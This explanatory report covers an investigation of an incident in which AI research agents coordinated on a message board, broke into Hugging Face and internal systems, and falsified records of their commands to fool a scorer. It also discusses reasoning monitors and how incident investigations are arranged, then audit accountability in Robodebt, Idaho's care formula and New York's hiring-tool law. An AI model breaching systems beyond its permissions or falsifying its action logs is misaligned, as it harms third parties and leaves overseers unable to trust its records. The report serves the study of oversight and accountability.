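OpenAI selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators had about 285 by the end of their first visit. To find out how much was missing, they later took 100 random messages from the archive and tried to identify the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

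For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They estimate that they ultimately obtained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. Some of the rest is missing because transcripts broke off early or because an agent's computing environment restarted and lost part of its history.

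This check was possible because the archive and the transcripts recorded the same messages separately. It can't detect activity that is missing from both, and some agents did exchange files through outside services. It also doesn't cover other dates. The investigation left out agents' use of message boards in training, which began in May, and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems up to July 19.

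The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times and found a median error of 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct the course of an attack that lasted days, but they may not establish which of two agents had an idea first.

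### Falsified records

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records of the agents' actions, showing one command where the agent's computer ran another. The agents were practising for the scorer they expected. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones. Their search missed at least one case they knew about from other evidence.

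Investigators would normally use a record of an agent's actions to check whether its reasoning is honest. Here they could also use the reasoning to check the record, because the agents wrote openly about their experiments with falsifying records. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word appears to have printed another, and the agent then wrote that the falsification had worked. The false records would have been much harder to find if the agents had falsified their reasoning as well.

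OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. This matters because a monitor that reads a falsified log might approve an action that never took place.

The message archive is probably authentic. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail. However, by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the archive until July 20.

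### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the scope on July 29. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the role of the test. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of their work. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They took no payment apart from the credits.

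Critics say this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI limited the questions, could cut the text, and can decide whether to invite the same people next time. Some critics want investigators with powers like those of the NTSB, which was able to trace the causes of the Tempe crash from the car's software to Uber's management.

Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They say METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important except in the redactions they point out. They also praise the company for answering their questions and sharing more data when asked.

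The pressure on the investigators probably affected the report's emphasis more than its facts, several of which are embarrassing for OpenAI. Their dependence on OpenAI for access seems more serious. The original plan was a single two-day visit, and they discovered the falsified records only on the third visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a report that was based on a minority of the relevant transcripts and did not mention the falsified records.

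The limits on scope also mean that the public has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour developed. The company reviewed chains of thought from past training and found that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The finding shows how useful recorded reasoning can be to a developer, but the outside investigators could not check it.

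### Would reasoning monitors have raised the alarm earlier?

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but it had paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's claim is plausible. The agents started their message board on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, so the monitors would have had more than two days of open discussion about cheating to detect. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. It also gives no test results or false-alarm rate to support the claim, and checking the claim was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

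In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written before either report came out, Küsters argues that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection, because a monitor that can detect misconduct in one transcript may not raise useful alerts across millions. Even a low rate of false alarms does add up over millions of runs. But the conclusion seems too pessimistic for this attack, because hundreds of agents wrote about the same plans, and a monitor might have needed to catch only a few of them.

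An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, an ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an earlier message board, but decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team at the company had noticed an agent using a message board a month earlier, as well as agents going online without permission. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared software store. It rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

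OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert from the reasoning monitors, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the same rule had applied to the security tool's alert in June, staff would probably have stopped the test without using the agents' chains of thought.

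## When an audit finds a fault, does anyone answer for it?

OpenAI's staff investigated a security alert in June 2026 and let the tests continue. Outside auditors often have even less influence, because most can't order an organisation to do anything. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept charging people false debts for almost three years after critics publicly explained the error in its arithmetic. In Idaho, disabled people sued over a flawed benefits formula and got the state to replace it. People could understand both calculations without special tools, so the different outcomes must have depended mostly on what they could do about the faults they knew of.

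### Seeing a fault and having power over it

Many people assume that outsiders who can see how a system works will understand it, and that once they understand it they can control it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that each step can fail. They list ten limits of transparency, and several concern power:

- Publicity works through shame, so it may have little effect on organisations that don't depend on a good reputation. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for transparency.
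- Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and do something about it.
- An organisation can hide a damaging document among thousands of harmless ones.
- If misconduct continues after everyone knows about it, people may become more cynical and the misconduct may spread.

Ananny and Crawford want overseers to examine a system's staff, rules and users as well as its code. In the invented loan case, the auditor would ask who at the bank can correct the move-in date and whether that person has any reason to do so. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often disclosure leads to change. They accept that seeing a system's inner workings can give insight and prompt further investigation.

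Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, puts more of the blame on the people in charge. An organisation that uses a system must have decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and an overseer can ask what justified that decision even if nobody can explain every output. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed applicants repay more often. Kroll says a proper review should reject the model, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. He calls it malpractice for an organisation to use an inadequate system that it never tried to understand. He wants organisations to record their assumptions, choices and tests, and he doubts that a right to have each decision explained would protect people.

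This is less convincing for the developer of a general-purpose language model, who can't test it for every use. But a bank that uses such a model to refuse loans has chosen one purpose, and a regulator can ask why the bank thought the model was suitable.

Ananny and Crawford are mainly concerned with outsiders who see a fault but can't change it, and Kroll with insiders who could have prevented it. Both problems are harder to solve if nobody knows who is responsible. Caputo treats responsibility as a separate question from whether outsiders can understand a decision. A points table shows the reasons for a refusal but not who must answer for them.

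### Robodebt: how averaging created a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. It then charged the person for any apparent overpayment. But by law, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

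Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her employer gives the tax office one total for the whole year. The system calculates

13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. With simplified, invented rules, she might get A$550 a fortnight, less 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by A$510 (0.6 × 850). Over 13 fortnights, the system would therefore find a debt of A$6,630, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to A$7,293. She actually owes nothing.

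Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, says in an Austaxpolicy article that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### Who knew, and who could object?

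A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later worked out who had known about the problem. The timeline below draws on the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and on the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law |
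| February 2015 | Two ministers received a paper saying that the plan would need new legislation, and one of them, Scott Morrison, approved further work |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approved a version that didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary |
| End of 2016 | Critics said publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the scheme followed the law |
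| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law |
| November 2019 | DHS stopped basing debts on averaging alone |

Specialists could therefore see the fault before the scheme began, but the paper that went to cabinet left out the part they objected to. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officials while the departments were preparing this proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman knew about averaging, but he also needed an honest account of the legal advice, which a clearer formula could not have supplied. His favourable report then helped the scheme continue, so the failed check did more harm than having no check would have done.

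The people with debts could not easily object. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS could have expected to average most people's incomes by default. Some people who logged in confirmed a correct yearly total without any warning that the system would use it to create a debt.

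A few people appealed to a tribunal and won, but each successful appeal could cancel one person's debt without affecting anyone else's. DHS did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's second level, where the cases would have become public. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission found that DHS felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and carried on. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran DHS's internal reviews admitted she had never read a major 2017 decision against the scheme.

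*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the government's lawyers among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme.

### What ended Robodebt

The scheme ended after lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid challenged it in the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato, a local government worker. Centrelink, the DHS agency that pays benefits, had averaged her income for the year in which she finished studying. It claimed she owed A$2,754, sent eight letters to an address she had left, and took her tax refund. It asked her former employer and bank what she had earned each fortnight only after she sued, and then found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

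In November 2019, a week after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments, news broke that DHS would no longer base debts on averaging alone. The government soon conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. The Canberra Times reports that the judge's orders, which both sides had accepted, set out how Centrelink had spread her income over 26 fortnights. The rule's simplicity probably helped, because a judge could follow the error without an expert in machine learning and the government would have struggled to defend it at a hearing.

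The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. Victims got redress about six years after the first legal warning.

The officials have faced much less. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its reasons, including that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction. The anti-corruption commission began an investigation in April 2025 that involved more than 40 witnesses. In 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

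Robodebt led to a detailed public explanation and official findings against two people, but neither was prosecuted. The investigation did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because important admissions they had made to it can't be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can force people to speak may learn more about what went wrong, but some of what it learns can't then be used to punish them.

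The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted in the royal commission's report. But according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned in November 2026 that the government risked repeating the scandal. The centre's example is a tool that decides how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessment staff are not allowed to correct its result. The government has consulted on rules for automated decisions but has set no date for a draft. In September, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would make agencies tell people when a decision is automated, explain the basis for it and let them ask for a review.

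### Idaho: a court orders the state to disclose a formula

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability in its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply. The state called the formula a trade secret and would not explain it. In January 2012 some of the people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, with help from the ACLU of Idaho, a civil-liberties organisation.

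The court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which was in a spreadsheet. Experts for the plaintiffs could then examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, one of the ACLU's lawyers, said the state had discarded about two thirds of its past records before building the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to replace it.

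Disclosure was decisive in this case, which supports the view that auditors need access. But the plaintiffs already had a judge who could act on what their experts found. If the state had simply published the spreadsheet in 2011, a family might have found the same errors and been unable to get them corrected. The case took more than four years from the first filing to the ruling, even though the formula was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet.

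### New York City: few employers publish their audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool that largely makes or guides hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

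group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group that does best

If the tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law doesn't define an acceptable ratio or require an employer to change or drop a tool with a low one. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools only assist a human and so fall outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because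 a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court.

The city has done little to find out which explanation is right. New York's State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. The city's information line misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about such tools. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

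Most rejected applicants can't know they have grounds for a complaint if the employer never told them about the tool. Enforcement that relies on complaints is therefore least likely to catch the employers who disclose the least.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

AI companies have offered outsiders much closer access than New York employers give. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are a first step toward keeping that promise.

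Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with a great deal of access to many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators may find things that no outsider could, but the company chooses them, and they may hope that it will invite them back. Banning fees would not by itself make evaluators independent, since METR's investigators felt a similar pressure without taking a fee.

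Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

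The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show that payment alone was responsible. Gujarat also had a legal limit for emissions and a regulator who could punish factories that exceeded it. AI evaluators have no comparable limit for most of what they measure, and random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can do the work. A regulator could still choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the company. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it still chooses the evaluator and decides how to respond to the findings.

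### Who decides that an incident needs an investigation?

METR proposed a procedure for serious incidents before its own investigators went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every case in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. Independent researchers would then lead, or at least closely review, a deeper investigation of the worst cases. METR had already described 44 incidents at major developers in May 2026, in some of which agents escaped their test environments or invented results.

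These investigators would ask what happened and also what caused it, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned repairs would work. To answer this, METR says, they need to:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could do only some of this work.

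METR would be an obvious candidate to carry out such investigations, so it has an interest in the proposal. The larger weakness is that the proposal relies on companies agreeing to be investigated. A company that expects an embarrassing answer can refuse or accept only a narrower set of questions. By contrast, the NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate the crash in Tempe.

The law does not fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The term covers four kinds of event:

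1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

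Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty. Nobody died or was injured. The fourth category comes closest to applying, because agents falsified records of their actions. But a developer could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer in a hacking test, and that the falsification did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

One argument for a narrow definition is that if developers had to report every agent that cheated on a test, the state might receive more reports than its staff could read, and the serious ones could get lost. METR's proposal suggests a compromise in which developers send brief records of many incidents and investigators examine only a few in depth. At present, a developer that finds clear evidence of misconduct in an agent's chain of thought has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, as long as the consequences stay below these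 thresholds.

### Where findings led to change

Some but not all of these findings changed what an organisation did. The table also includes two earlier cases, Upstart's lending model and Amsterdam's decision to drop its welfare model.

| Case | Standard for judging the result | Who could require a change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2017 | Benefits law | The Ombudsman could only recommend | The scheme continued |
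| Robodebt, 2019 | Benefits law | Federal Court | DHS stopped relying on averaging alone |
| Idaho's care budgets | Constitutional due process | Federal court | The state agreed to replace the formula |
| New York's hiring tools | None for the impact ratio | The city, but only for missing audits and notices | Few published audits |
| Upstart | Disputed | Nobody | Upstart declined a key recommendation |
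| Amsterdam | The city's own goals for the trial | The city | The city dropped the model |

In each case that led to change, somebody could compare the finding with a standard that existed before the audit. Amato's lawyers could point to a law that based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Upstart and its monitor had no such agreed standard. Auditors of frontier models will often lack one too, because few laws specify how often an agent may deceive its users.

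In these cases, somebody also had the authority to stop the system and a reason to do so. In Australia and Idaho it was a court, but in Amsterdam it was the system's owner, the city. The city had tried its model on a limited scale with measurable goals, so it could drop the project without losing much. Australia's Robodebt, by contrast, was part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, which gave officials a strong reason not to examine it closely.

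Amato and the Idaho plaintiffs also had lawyers from organisations that could take on a long case. Few people could afford to hire a lawyer over a debt of A$2,754, even though the same error had affected hundreds of thousands of others. These cases are few and all became public, so they can't show how much each condition matters or how many similar faults never reached a court.

Accountability may also depend on whether the government gains from delay. In Idaho, the court blocked the budget cuts while the case continued, so the state could not save money by prolonging it. Under Robodebt, the government kept collecting while people objected, and it took Amato's refund of A$1,709.87 before she knew it claimed she owed anything.
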